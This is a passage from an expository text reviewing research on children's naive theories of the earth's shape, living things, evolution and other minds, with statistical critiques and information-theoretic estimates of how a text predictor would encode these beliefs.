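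The hollow earth model lets a child accept that the earth is a ball while still believing that the ground is flat and "down" is the same direction for everyone. Given those beliefs, people can't live on the outside, where the ground would curve and anyone on the underside would fall off, so the child places them on a flat floor inside the ball. The child can then say, without contradiction, that the earth is round and has an edge, where the floor meets the shell. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), in *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, point out that such a child has already accepted an important part of the science, that the earth is an object in space.

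To assign children to models, the researchers listed the answers each model implied and looked for the best match to each child's answers. They allowed each child one "acceptable deviation" if it could have come from a misunderstanding or a drawing convention. By this rule, 49 of the 60 children (82%) had a consistent model, and the other 11 counted as mixed. Later summaries give a figure of 80 to 85% across this line of research.

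### How many children match by chance

Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, objected that Vosniadou and Brewer had derived the models partly from the same answers they then used the models to classify. Vosniadou and Brewer had revised the expected patterns after examining the data, much as Ioannides and Vosniadou later did with the meanings of force. A child could count as having the spherical model despite saying that people look up to see the earth.

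Vosniadou and Brewer compared the children's combinations of answers with random combinations and found a significant difference. But some of their questions overlapped. They asked where people live and where the children's home town, Champaign, is. They also asked whether the earth has an edge and whether anyone can fall off it. A child's answers to such pairs will agree whether or not the child has a model of the earth.

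Nobes and colleagues therefore fixed the patterns in advance. They interviewed 167 children aged 4 to 8 in East London, about half from Gujarati families and half white. Each child chose among three plastic models (a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc) and then answered three questions with two options each. 85% chose the ball, 67% said that you can't fall off the edge, 71% said that people can live all over the world and 53% said that the sky is all around. There were 24 possible combinations of answers (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), of which four matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models.

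If the answers were unrelated, the probability of each combination would be the product of the probabilities of its parts. For four correct answers, this is

0.85 × 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21.

By this calculation, 31.2% of the children should have matched a model by chance, and 35.8% did, which was not a significant difference. Three quarters of the children who matched a model had answered everything correctly. Only one child gave the full set of flat-earth answers, and nobody used the ball and the disc together to show a dual earth. Only one combination of answers was noticeably more common than chance predicted (six children instead of 1.5), and it fitted none of the models.

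With the same figures, if any single mismatch were acceptable, 18 of the 24 combinations would fit a model, and unrelated answers would fit one about 86% of the time. Vosniadou and Brewer asked many more questions and accepted only certain deviations, so chance fits would have been less common in their study. A 2004 study by Vosniadou's group allowed no deviations. But 80% agreement means little until someone calculates how much agreement to expect from children who have no model.

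Encoding one London child's answers takes 4.6 bits if all 24 combinations are treated as equally likely. It takes 3.5 bits if the code uses the percentages for each question and treats the questions as unrelated. Assuming that 80% of children give one of the four model combinations, in equal numbers, takes 5.1 bits, which is worse than treating all combinations as equally likely.

Forced choices may also have led children to guess, which would hide any mental model they had. Nobes and colleagues replied that guessing should have lowered the scores, whereas even their 4- and 5-year-olds seemed to know more than Vosniadou and Brewer's older children. The difference in question format weakens this reply, because a child who guesses is right half the time when there are two options but seldom right when the question is open. Among the youngest children, 53% said that people can live all over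 the world, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing explains less well why 63% of them picked the ball from three models.

Nobes and his colleagues concluded that children collect facts about the earth one at a time and have no theory until the scientific one connects them. In this view, as in diSessa's, knowledge starts out fragmented, but children get the fragments from parents, teachers and books, whereas diSessa's p-prims come from personal experience.

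### Drawings, plastic models and two senses of "earth"

The two teams had differed in both their questions and their materials. Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Children's representations of the earth*, varied the two separately with 59 six-year-olds. They used open or forced-choice questions, and children either drew the earth or used three-dimensional models. Drawing and open questions each increased the number of children who seemed to have a naive model. With three-dimensional models and forced-choice questions, more children matched the scientific model and more gave inconsistent answers.

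Children of this age find drawing hard, and a child who can't draw a ball may draw a circle with people standing on top. In another study, reported by the London team in 2003, children drew the earth and chose a plastic model of it, two weeks apart. The drawings closely resembled those from Illinois, but most children's drawings had little or no relation to the model they chose. Many who had drawn something like a dual or hollow earth picked the ball. Difficulty with drawing can't fully explain such answers, though, because when Vosniadou's group asked Indian children to model the earth in clay or choose a model, they still found hollow spheres and discs, but no dual earths.

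Language may also partly explain the dual earth. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses an interview with a girl called Darcy, who agrees that the earth is not round when the interviewer uses the word for the ground, then insists that it is round, in contrast to the flat ground. She seems to contradict herself, but Ingold considers her perfectly consistent. Adults call both the planet and the soil "earth" without believing in two planets, though Vosniadou and Brewer would say that Darcy believes in two earths.

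### Astronomers who fail the test

If the questions are ambiguous, people who know the right answers should also get them wrong. In *Mental models or methodological artefacts?*, Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009) gave 484 adults either the original task or a version with clearer wording. Many adults given the original task produced the same "naive" drawings and answers as children. Adults given the clearer version produced substantially fewer of these responses.

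Some of those adults may have been unsure about the earth, so in 2022 Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki tested 44 people who could not have been: 27 professional astronomers and 17 postgraduate and postdoctoral students at the Paris and Toulouse observatories. When asked where people live, 29 chose "only on the top of the earth" and 17 chose "all around the earth" (some chose both). When asked whether the earth has an end or edge, 21 said yes. When asked what is below the earth, 17 said the ground, 16 said sky or space, and one wrote, "I don't know what this question means".

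When the researchers applied the original coding scheme to the 42 astronomers who had drawn the earth, only 18 had a scientific model, and 13 of those 18 qualified only because the scheme allowed an acceptable deviation. When the researchers counted each astronomer's least scientific answers, the number with a scientific model fell to 11.

For comparison, they used two groups of 6- and 7-year-olds from an earlier study. One group had answered the original questions, and the other had answered reworded ones, which began by asking the child to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship.

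| | Children, original wording | Children, new wording | Astronomers, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 42 | 85 | 44 |
| Drawing is scientific | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| The earth is "round like a ball" | 31% | 91% | 40% |
| A long walk ends where it began | 45% | 67% | 74% |
| Sky or space is below the earth | 48% | 76% | 34% |
| All answers together fit the scientific model | 38% | 54% | 43% |

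The astronomers scored low on shape, but most of those marked wrong had called the earth a slightly flattened ball, which is more accurate. Their expertise caused a few other "errors", such as saying that the sun moves, on the grounds that it orbits the centre of the galaxy. Nobes and colleagues accept that such points would not trouble a child, but report that most of the astronomers' complaints resembled those of children and other adults.

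The experiment shows that the questions can make a coherent theory look incoherent. It is weaker evidence about where the naive models came from, because no astronomer's answers fitted the flat, hollow or dual earth model, and those that didn't fit the scientific model were all classed as mixed. Ambiguous questions alone would therefore scatter people's answers more than organise them into the patterns that Vosniadou and Brewer reported. To explain those patterns, a critic also has to blame the drawings, the overlapping questions or the flexible coding.

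Better wording did not remove all the contradictions. Of the 85 children who heard the new version, 77 said the earth was round like a ball, but 21 said that a long walk would lead to its end or edge, so at least 13 must have said both. The hollow earth was supposed to explain this kind of contradiction, but only two of the 85 children drew one.

All the astronomers presumably believed the same thing about where people live, so a predictor could store that belief once. It would still need 1.3 bits to encode each astronomer's answer, because the shared belief doesn't determine whether an astronomer was imagining the view from the ground or from space. The selector here specifies how a person understood the question.

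### Latent class analysis

Vosniadou's method can find only the models that a researcher has thought of, and it requires an arbitrary decision about how close a match must be. Latent class analysis starts from the answers. It assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden groups, or classes, and that each class has its own probability for every answer. The probability of a whole set of answers is then

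P(x1, …, xm) = Σ_c π_c × P(x1 | c) × … × P(xm | c),

where π_c is the share of people in class c and P(xj | c) is the probability that someone in that class gives answer xj to question j. A computer finds the shares and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely, first for one class, then for two, and so on.

If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, the analysis should find a class whose members nearly always say that the earth is flat, that people live only on top and that a long walk ends at the edge, as well as similar classes for the hollow and dual earths. If a single class fits well, the children do not divide into groups with different models. The probability of each answer within a class need not be 0 or 1, so the method allows for children who have a firm model but sometimes make mistakes. This is an advantage over the studies of force, where such mistakes could have made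 consistent children look fragmented.

Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, so researchers need a reason to stop. They can test whether a given number of classes fits acceptably, or they can penalise size. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, amounts to choosing the smallest value of

−log2 P(D | M) + (k / 2) log2 n,

where n is the number of respondents and k is the number of probabilities that the model has to estimate. This has the same form as the two-part code, with the cost of the answers on the left and that of the model on the right. Each probability costs about ½ log2 n bits because a sample of n people determines it only roughly, and there is no point in stating it more precisely than that.

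The penalty also determines how many children are needed to establish a model. Suppose a test has ten questions with four options each. A new class requires 30 probabilities and its share of the sample, which together add 92 bits when the sample is 60 children. If five of the 60 believe in a dual earth, the class has to save 18 bits for each of them, but a child's ten answers take only 20 bits to encode without any theory. In a sample of 381, the class adds 133 bits, but the same proportion would be about 32 children, so it has to save only about 4 bits for each. A sample of 60 could therefore hardly support a separate model for a small minority, even if those children really held it.

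Straatemeier, van der Maas and Jansen (2008), in *Children’s knowledge of the earth*, applied the method to much larger samples of Dutch children, with 328 in a pilot (aged 4 to 11) and 381 in the main experiment. They wrote a paper-and-pencil test whose options included the answers implied by each of the common models, so a child who believed in a hollow earth could choose the matching answer to every question. The classes in the children's answers did not support the naive models that Vosniadou and Brewer had proposed. Answers became more consistent with age, as one would expect if children's knowledge stays fragmented until the scientific account connects it. The analysis could have missed a model held by only a handful of children, but it is unlikely to have missed one as common as the interviews had suggested.

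### Whether forced choice supplies the answer

Vosniadou and her colleagues had replied in 2004 to the earlier forced-choice studies. They argued that a choice between one scientific and one intuitive answer favours the scientific one, especially if nobody asks the child for reasons. They also argued that such questions encourage the child to reason from a spherical earth, which discourages any other model from forming, and that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

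The Dutch test is a good answer to the complaint about narrow choices, and *Is the world round or flat?* provides similar evidence. In that study, 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults chose from a full range of possible answers, and even the youngest children preferred the scientific ones. Straatemeier and colleagues add that well-designed multiple-choice tests have revealed children's wrong strategies in other areas, such as predicting which way a balance scale will tip.

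Even with a longer list of options, children may simply recognize the ball as the right answer, because it is still on the list. Other studies avoided lists but may have given a different hint. A child asked to imagine looking out of a spaceship has been told that the earth can be seen from space. Researchers in Sweden put a globe in front of the children, which showed them the answer.

The best evidence against the reply comes from studies that kept Vosniadou's own method. In 2011 Frède and her colleagues repeated the drawings and open questions. They got results similar to Vosniadou and Brewer's when they used the original coding scheme, but found no evidence of naive models when they tested the same answers statistically for coherence. The children were not given a list of options that could have suggested the sphere, so the difference must have come from the analysis. Hannust and Kikas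 likewise found that, in children as young as two, combinations of answers suggesting a coherent model were no more common than chance would predict.

The looser framework theory that Vosniadou and Skopeliti defend allows children to be inconsistent, so it is compatible with nearly all these results. But a test can support the synthetic models only if more children match them than chance predicts, and the statistical studies did not find this.

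### The cost of a hollow earth

A predictor built from the original interviews would contain six models and a selector of up to log2 6 ≈ 2.6 bits for each child. One built from the London study would contain the scientific model and a success rate for each question. The number of models therefore depends partly on how researchers ask their questions. Open answers may be the better guide for predicting text, since people who write about the earth are not choosing among plastic models. But the predictor then has to handle the ambiguities that confused the astronomers.

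If some children do believe in a hollow earth, their theory may take few extra bits to encode alongside the scientific account. Suppose the scientific account consists of four clauses of 50 bits each: the earth is a ball, it floats in space, people live all around it and things fall towards its centre. The hollow-earth theory changes only where people live and which way things fall, so a predictor that already stores the scientific account needs 100 more bits to add it. But each account takes 200 bits on its own, so the true one has no compression advantage here.

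If children have only separate facts, the predictor does not have to store a rival theory. For the London children, it needs five probabilities, two for the choice of model and one for each of the other questions. These take about 18 bits, at about 3.7 bits each, and the answers of the 162 children who responded to every question take about 570 bits.

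## Living things and evolution

Children have first-hand experience of living things, unlike the shape of the earth. They themselves eat, grow and fall ill, and many look after pets or water plants. Inagaki and Hatano (1994) wrote in *Young Children's Personifying and Vitalistic Biology* that all the major investigators agreed that young children have theories, or something equivalent, about living things. The investigators disagreed about whether these theories were biological or borrowed from what children know about people's wishes and intentions.

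### From "alive" to vital force

Piaget's interviews led to the view that young children think clouds and bicycles are alive. Waxman and Medin describe other tasks in which children make the opposite error, counting animals but not plants as alive. Richards and Siegler found that fewer than 20% of children aged 4 to 5, and only half of those aged 6 to 7, counted people, animals and plants, and nothing else, as alive.

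Carey argued in 1985 that children under about 10 have no separate theory of biology. They don't know how organs work, so they explain eating, growing and dying by what someone wants, as they do behaviour. In her best-known experiment, she told children that people have an organ they had never heard of, then asked which other things have it. The more an animal seemed like a person, the more likely four-year-olds were to say it had the organ. When told instead that dogs have the organ, they were less likely to extend it to people than they were to extend it from people to dogs. Adults, who think of people as one kind of mammal, show much less of this asymmetry. Carey argued that the meaning of "alive" changes for children as they come to understand that bodies keep themselves going, and that plants do this too. Waxman and Medin have since argued that the human-centred pattern depends on children's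 experience of nature and on their culture.

The word "alive" may cause some of the errors, much as "force" and "earth" did. Massey and Gelman showed 3- and 4-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, animal-like statues and vehicles, and asked whether each could go up and down a hill by itself. About 85% of the answers were correct. Yet the same children often answered incorrectly when asked which of these things were alive.

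Inagaki and Hatano proposed that children explain bodily processes by vitalism before they know any physiology. According to *Vitalistic causality in young children's naive biology* (2004), children think that a vital force taken from food and water makes people active, protects them from illness and lets them grow, and that the same holds for animals and even plants. One child told the researchers that hands would die without blood because blood brings them energy.

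Few children said such things unprompted, so Inagaki and Hatano gave 6-year-olds, 8-year-olds and college students a choice of three explanations for each of six bodily processes. For breathing in, the choices were an intention (people want to feel good), a vital force (the chest takes vital power from the air) and a physiological mechanism (the lungs exchange oxygen for carbon dioxide). The 6-year-olds chose the vital force 54% of the time and an intention 25% of the time, while older participants increasingly chose the physiological explanation. The 6-year-olds did not use vitalism to explain everything people do. Asked why a boy called Taro approached a pretty girl, 80% of them said that he wanted to be her friend, and only 20% that his heart urged him to.

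The experiment is good evidence against the claim that 6-year-olds explain bodies only by wishes. It is weaker evidence that each child has a theory, because 54% is a group average and does not show how often any one child chose the same kind of explanation. Encoding a choice takes 1.45 bits on average using the three percentages, and 1.585 without them. Inagaki and Hatano also admit that children may think of the organs themselves as having intentions, which would make their biology partly psychological. The two sides have since moved closer. Zaitchik (2014), citing research by Carey's group as well as by Inagaki and Hatano, says that vitalism first emerges at 6 or 7 on average.

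The way children reason about unfamiliar animals and plants is better evidence for a compact naive biology. Inagaki and Hatano asked 6-year-olds what would happen to a grasshopper if someone fed it ten times a day, if its owner left it behind in a shop, and if the person who looked after it died. One child said the overfed grasshopper would get dizzy and die, because it is like a person in this respect. The child also said that the grasshopper would stay in the shop because, unlike a person, it couldn't walk out of its cage, and that it would feel unhappy if the person who looked after it died. Another child thought a tulip would be sad too, but unable to say so.

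One rule produces all of these answers, both right and wrong: expect a thing to do what a person would do, unless you know it can't. The wrong answers occur where a child doesn't know enough to reject the comparison. At 50 bits per clause, as in the earlier examples, the rule takes about 100 bits. It can be this short because a predictor of human text already has to store a great deal about people.

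### Where species come from

Evolution is much harder to observe than growth or illness. Most children who are asked about the origin of species have probably never thought about it, so any consistent answers must come from assumptions they already hold. The most likely one is essentialism, the belief that members of a species share a hidden nature that gives them their typical traits. Psychologists have found this belief in several cultures, in children as young as four.

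Samarapungavan and Wiers (1997), in *Children's Thoughts on the Origin of Species*, interviewed 9- and 12-year-olds about how species began and why they differ. The figures are in Samarapungavan and Wiers (1994), in *Do Children have Epistemic Constructs about Explanatory Frameworks*, an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same study. Each of 35 Dutch children answered 16 questions in an interview of about 50 minutes, which included drawing family trees and placing animals on time lines. Of these, 28 (80%) used one of five frameworks consistently:

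- *Pure essentialism* (9 children): today's species have always existed and hardly change, though some die out.
- *Dinosaur essentialism* (8): the first animals were dinosaurs, which were bigger, hairier versions of today's species and gradually shrank.
- *Spontaneous generation* (5): the first species grew from lifeless matter or tiny seeds that already contained their blueprints.
- *Creationism* (3): God made the species.
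- *Evolution by use* (3): land animals descend from tiny sea creatures, and giraffes have long necks because their ancestors stretched for leaves and passed on the result.

The other seven children gave mixed answers. One said that life began with tiny sea creatures and later that people had always existed.

Pure essentialism, the belief that species never change, explains some odd reactions to the interview. Asked how giraffes came to have long necks, an 11-year-old replied that the neck did not come into being but was always there. An 8-year-old called it "a rotten question" because nobody in the world could answer it. Of the 22 children in the first three groups, 17 said that biology could not answer questions about origins.

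The frameworks take few bits to encode because the first four overlap so much. If pure essentialism takes four clauses of 50 bits each, and each of the next three frameworks changes one clause, a predictor can store all four in 350 bits instead of 800. These four frameworks cover 25 of the 35 children. Specifying which of the six categories (including the mixed one) a child belongs to takes 2.5 bits on average, slightly less than for the Greek children's meanings of force.

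Two judges agreed on 93% of the classifications, which shows only that they applied the same standard. As with the models of the earth, some children's answers may have matched a framework by chance, especially since the judges considered all of a child's answers together before assigning a framework.

### One wrong premise about species

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, measured consistency more directly. In Darwin's theory, individuals vary, and a species changes because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Many of Darwin's contemporaries thought that the species changes as a whole, with each generation better adapted than its parents. Shtulman calls this view transformational and suspected that modern students hold it too. He gave 42 high-school and college students and three biologists a test with five questions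 on each of six topics. To keep religious belief from affecting the answers, he asked everyone to answer according to Darwin's theory, whether or not they accepted it.

Three of the questions show how much follows from the transformational premise:

- *Moths*: participants shaded 25 outlines to show the colour of a moth species at five dates during the 19th century, while soot was darkening the countryside. If the whole species changes, all the moths darken together. On Darwin's theory, moths that are already dark become more common. 47% drew something close to the first pattern and 22% something close to the second.
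- *Woodpeckers*: a species has beaks one inch long, but its only food lives an inch and a half under the bark. If the species responds to its needs, the young should have longer beaks than their parents, and about two in five participants said so. On Darwin's theory, longer and shorter beaks are equally likely among the offspring, because variation is random.
- *Basketball*: a youth team plays better than it did last season. Darwin's explanation of adaptation is most like the option that more people tried out for the same number of places, and about half chose it. The others chose an explanation in which the players themselves changed, by growing taller, gaining experience or practising harder.

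The premise that a species changes whenever it has to also affects answers about extinction. Someone who holds it will not expect many species to die out, and 40% of participants drew a family tree of bacteria in which no branch had ended.

Shtulman scored each answer as positive if it was Darwinian and negative if it was transformational, then added up the scores for each topic. Of the 45 participants, 89% had scores with the same sign on at least four of the six topics, but tossing a coin for each topic would produce this result 69% of the time. The stricter counts are more convincing, since 71% of participants had the same sign on at least five topics, compared with 22% expected from coin tosses, and 31% had the same sign on all six, compared with 3%.

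Even so, if exceptions were equally likely on any topic, encoding one participant's six signs would take about 5 bits, only one fewer than encoding six coin tosses. Shtulman's data suggest that exceptions are more likely on some topics than on others. Grouping the participants statistically by their answers produced 11 Darwinians (including the biologists), 19 transformationists and an unexpected group of 15 in between. The middle group resembled the Darwinians on inheritance and adaptation but the transformationists on the other four topics. Shtulman thinks they had added two slogans, "survival of the fittest" and "acquired traits are not inherited", to a transformational view. If so, a predictor could store the slogans and the topics that trigger them instead of treating these answers as random exceptions.

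Transformationists mostly rejected Darwin's answer, but they agreed much less on an alternative. Five questions like the one about basketball each offered one Darwinian option and three others, in which the members of the group grew, improved automatically or tried harder. On average, transformationists chose the Darwinian option 0.3 times out of five, automatic improvement 2.0 times, growth 1.7 times and effort once. Knowing that someone is a transformationist therefore lets us predict with 94% confidence that they will answer one of these questions wrongly, but it barely helps us predict which wrong option they will choose. Specifying that option takes 1.53 bits, compared with 1.585 if all three were equally likely.

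Shtulman also noticed that transformationists rarely kept to one kind of analogy, and he inferred that they had not thought much about how adaptation works before taking the test. He concluded that their view is a theory if the word means any self-consistent set of beliefs about causes, even a sparse and unspoken one, but not if it means an explicit, highly integrated set. He concedes a good deal to the pieces view, but still holds that one assumption affects answers on all six topics.

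What people say about Darwin poorly predicts which view of evolution they hold. Twelve of the 19 transformationists agreed that natural selection best explains how species adapt, so knowing that someone accepts natural selection helps little in predicting how they will shade the moths.

### Three general habits of thought

Another explanation of the same answers is that people rely on the element "need is a reason for change," without any belief about species. According to *Misconceptions Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow*, Southerland and her colleagues found signs of this element in pupils from second to twelfth grade, though they couldn't rule out that the pupils held a theory. Shtulman's transformationists used phrases such as "need to" and "in order to" three times as often as his Darwinians, which fits either explanation.

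Coley and Tanner (2015), in *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions*, proposed that many misconceptions in biology come from three general habits:

- *Essentialist thinking* treats the members of a kind as alike underneath, so people overlook the variation that natural selection needs.
- *Purpose-based thinking* explains things by what they are for, so people say that a trait appeared because the animal needed it.
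- *Human-centred thinking* uses people as the model for other living things. People eat food, so plants must get theirs from the soil.

Coley and Tanner asked 137 undergraduates to rate their agreement with six misconceptions, each linked to one of the habits, and to explain their answers in writing. According to Northeastern University's *Why biology students have misconceptions about science*, 93% of the 69 biology majors and 98% of the 68 other students agreed with at least one. Students who agreed with a misconception tended to show the matching habit in their written explanations. This link was stronger among the biology majors, and Coley and Tanner suggest that university teaching may reinforce such habits.

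One weakness is that both measures came from the same answers. A student who has just agreed that plants get food from the soil will probably mention eating when asked why. Betz, Leffers and colleagues avoided this problem in *Relations Between Intuitive Biological Thought and Scientific Misconceptions* by measuring the habits separately, again with 137 students. Of the three habits, only purpose-based thinking predicted agreement with purpose-based misconceptions, as one would expect if each habit produces its own errors.

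Other studies differ on how separate essentialist and purpose-based thinking are. *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016) reports that the two may begin independently but show signs of merging by the age of 7 or 8. But *Undergraduate Biology Students' Teleological and Essentialist Misconceptions* (2018), a study of 93 first-year biology students, reports no association between agreement with purpose-based statements and agreement with essentialist ones. The students' consistency also varied from one misconception to another. Nielson, Pitt and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts*, found that human-centred language predicted agreement with misconceptions, but that its frequency depended on the topic.

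A few habits can generate many errors, especially in combination. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies* explains the idea that humans exist in order to be at the top of the evolutionary tree as human-centred thinking combined with the assumption of design. But the three habits do not amount to a theory of living things, because they aren't specifically about biology and none of them follows from the others. In a theory, correcting one principle should cast doubt on the others, but a student who gives up the idea that traits appear because animals need them has no logical reason to stop thinking that plants eat soil.

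A habit of reasoning also doesn't determine when people will use it. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* gives the example that it is fine to say a man exercises in order to get bigger muscles, but wrong to say a virus mutated in order to spread better. Both explanations have the same form, so predicting misconceptions also requires knowing where people overextend it.

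In an invented example, a course gives rise to sixty misconceptions. A predictor that stores each one separately, with 30 bits for its content and 20 for its trigger, needs 3,000 bits. If three habits of 30 bits each supply the content of all sixty, the habits take 90 bits and the triggers 1,200, for a total of 1,290. Triggers then make up 93% of the total. A short list of habits is therefore compatible with the pieces view, which holds that the space goes to recording which situations trigger which element.

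### Two accounts in one head

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether learning the science replaces the naive idea, an assumption behind most of the examples so far. They published the full study in 2012. They gave 150 college students 200 scientific statements from ten domains, including evolution, genetics, physiology and astronomy, and asked them to judge as quickly as possible whether each was true. Half of the statements had the same truth value on the naive and scientific views, such as "the moon goes round the earth". The other half had different truth values, such as "the earth goes round the sun". Each half contained both true and false statements, so a general tendency to answer "true" could not produce a difference between the halves.

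Students were slower and less accurate in all ten domains when the scientific and naive views disagreed. According to Scientific American, they should have done equally well whether or not the views agreed if science had simply replaced the naive ideas. In a later study, Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington compared 104 younger adults (average age about 20) with 48 older adults (average age 65). The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but the conflict slowed them down more, so four more decades of life had not removed the naive ideas.

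Slower answers do not show whether the surviving idea is a theory or a single belief. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young note that people verify "bubbles have weight" more slowly than "bricks have weight". A lingering theory of matter could cause the delay, but so could a single belief, such as that things which float upward weigh nothing. Familiarity may also explain some of the delay, since people talk about the weight of bricks more often than the weight of bubbles. Brain imaging has a similar limitation. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites scans that show more activity in areas associated with inhibition when people reason about counterintuitive science. This would be expected if they were suppressing a wrong answer, but the scans do not show how that answer is organized.

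People also mix accounts when they are not under time pressure. In *How museum visitors reason about evolution*, all the visitors gave mixed explanations, drawing on intuitive, evolutionary and sometimes creationist reasoning. Because the visitors were adults, this result does not contradict the finding that most of the Dutch children were consistent. It suggests that people may add new accounts without discarding old ones.

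When a naive and a correct view coexist in a person, knowing everything the person believes would still not determine their next answer. Suppose that a student under time pressure is right about 90% of the statements on which the two views agree and 75% of those on which they disagree. Encoding whether an answer is right takes 0.47 bits where the views agree and 0.81 bits where they disagree, even though the student has learned the correct account of both kinds of statement. The extra 0.34 bits are needed to encode which view the student used.

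Context can affect whether people give a scientific or an intuitive answer. Shtulman and Young placed pictures between the statements to suggest either a scientific or an everyday interpretation. Students who saw the scientific pictures judged counterintuitive statements more accurately than those who saw the everyday ones, but no faster. In a second experiment, teaching that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions also improved accuracy without increasing speed. The conflict between scientific and intuitive ideas evidently remained, even though people answered more accurately. A predictor of written text often has access to such context. If the preceding page comes from a biology textbook, the scientific answer is likely to follow, whereas a conversation about why a cat has claws may lead to an explanation in terms of purpose, even when the same person wrote both.

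## Other people's minds

The child who thought a tulip could be sad was applying what children know about people. If children work out how animals and plants behave by comparing them with people, their knowledge of minds ought to be better organised than their knowledge of living things, which would make it a good place to look for a coherent theory. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the everyday ability to explain behaviour by beliefs, wishes and feelings, but Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, note that researchers disagree about whether this ability resembles a theory at all.

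### The false-belief task

In a story Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often answer correctly that he will look in the cupboard. Many three-year-olds say the drawer, although they remember where Maxi put the chocolate.

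When choosing between two places, young three-year-olds are right less than half the time, which is worse than they would do if they were merely confused and guessing. In a study by Flavell and his colleagues, three-year-olds knew that a cup behind a screen was blue. A woman who couldn't see the cup said she thought it was white. When asked what colour she thought it was, the children tended to say blue, though they only had to repeat what she had just said.

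Wellman and colleagues collected 77 articles that reported 178 studies, and used 143 of the studies. These contained 591 conditions, each a group of children who did one version of the task. The main analysis covered 362 well-controlled conditions in which children judged someone else's belief. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the best-fitting curve was

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

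The odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), almost triple with each year of age. Children were wrong more than 80% of the time at 30 months, right half the time at 44 months, and right about 75% of the time at 56 months. Encoding an answer therefore takes less than 0.72 bits at 30 months, a full bit at 44 months, and 0.82 bits at 56 months, so the youngest children are slightly easier to predict than children two years older.

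The curve hardly depended on the details of the task. Children did equally well whether Maxi was a doll or a real person, and whether they were asked where he would look, what he would think or what he would say. They also did as well on a second kind of task, in which they find sweets in a crayon box and say what someone who has not looked inside will expect. Children began to succeed at different ages in different countries, but the improvement with age was similar everywhere, including among Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru.

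Group averages do not show whether individual children are consistent, but 52 of the conditions included some evidence on this. When children heard two similar stories, their answers agreed 84% of the time. If the two answers were unrelated, they would agree that often only if about 91% of the group gave the same answer to each story, and on the fitted curve children do not reach 91% correct until they are nearly six. Mayes and colleagues gave 23 children three tasks in one session. Eleven were wrong on all three, seven were right on all three, and five were mixed. If the children's answers had been unrelated but their overall success rate the same, only six or seven would have been consistent, instead of 18.

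This is better evidence of consistency than most studies of force provide. But the stories are very similar, and the pupils who kicked the dynaturtle also seemed to have a theory as long as every question was about a kick.

### From wishes to beliefs

Gopnik and Wellman explain the change by saying that children replace one theory of mind with another. In Wellman's version, the first is a desire psychology. The child understands that people want things, see things and have feelings, but not that they have a mental picture of the world that may be wrong. Such a child reasons that Maxi wants his chocolate and the chocolate is in the drawer, so he will go to the drawer. Children later adopt a belief–desire psychology, in which what people do depends on both what they want and what they believe.

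*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* describes how the concepts in the later theory connect. What Maxi saw determines what he believes about the chocolate. He searches because he wants the chocolate, and he looks where he believes it is. His wish and his false belief together explain why he is surprised and disappointed when he finds the cupboard empty. Someone who learns that beliefs can be false therefore has reason to change several predictions at once. The three habits behind misconceptions in biology lacked such connections.

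Children's mistakes about their own past beliefs also support the account. When asked what they thought was in the crayon box before they opened it, young children often say sweets, although they said crayons a minute earlier. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 conditions of this kind with 118 similar ones about another person and found nearly the same success rates at every age. We would expect this if children apply a single theory to everyone, including themselves.

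However, the first theory may be less definite than it looks. When Maxi's chocolate had been eaten, the youngest children performed at about chance. They should have given systematic wrong answers in this version of the task too if they thought beliefs always copy reality, as Wellman had once suggested. Wellman and colleagues concluded that young children probably do not understand belief yet, rather than having a wrong idea of it.

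Passing the task may not require the second theory either. In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues propose that children go through a stage when they think that someone who can't see an object doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Since there are only two places to look, this rule gives the right answer about Maxi for the wrong reason, but it fails when nobody moves the chocolate.

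| Rule | Mother moves the chocolate to the drawer | Nobody moves the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| People look where the thing is | Drawer (wrong) | Cupboard (right) |
| People who can't see the thing look in the wrong place | Cupboard (right) | Drawer (wrong) |
| People look where they believe the thing is | Cupboard (right) | Cupboard (right) |

Fabricius and his colleagues studied 580 children aged 4 to 7 and report that children fail several true-belief tasks, which should be the easy ones. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, describe a rival explanation, that the testing situation misleads the children. Children may suspect a trick when an adult asks something so obvious. If Fabricius is right, part of the steep rise in the age curve comes from children replacing one short false rule with another.

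### An ordered scale of tasks

If children build each theory of mind out of the one before, they should master its concepts in a common order. Wellman and Liu (2004) tested this with five tasks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, studies of hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have found the same order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest:

- *Diverse desires*: two people can want different things.
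- *Diverse beliefs*: two people can have different beliefs about the same situation.
- *Knowledge access*: someone may not know a thing that is true.
- *False belief*: someone may believe a thing that is false.
- *Hidden emotion*: someone can feel one way and look another.

Peterson and Wellman later added a harder task about sarcasm. In *Advanced scaling and modeling of children’s theory of mind competencies*, Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues report that 41% of typically developing children aged seven and a half to eleven and a half solved it.

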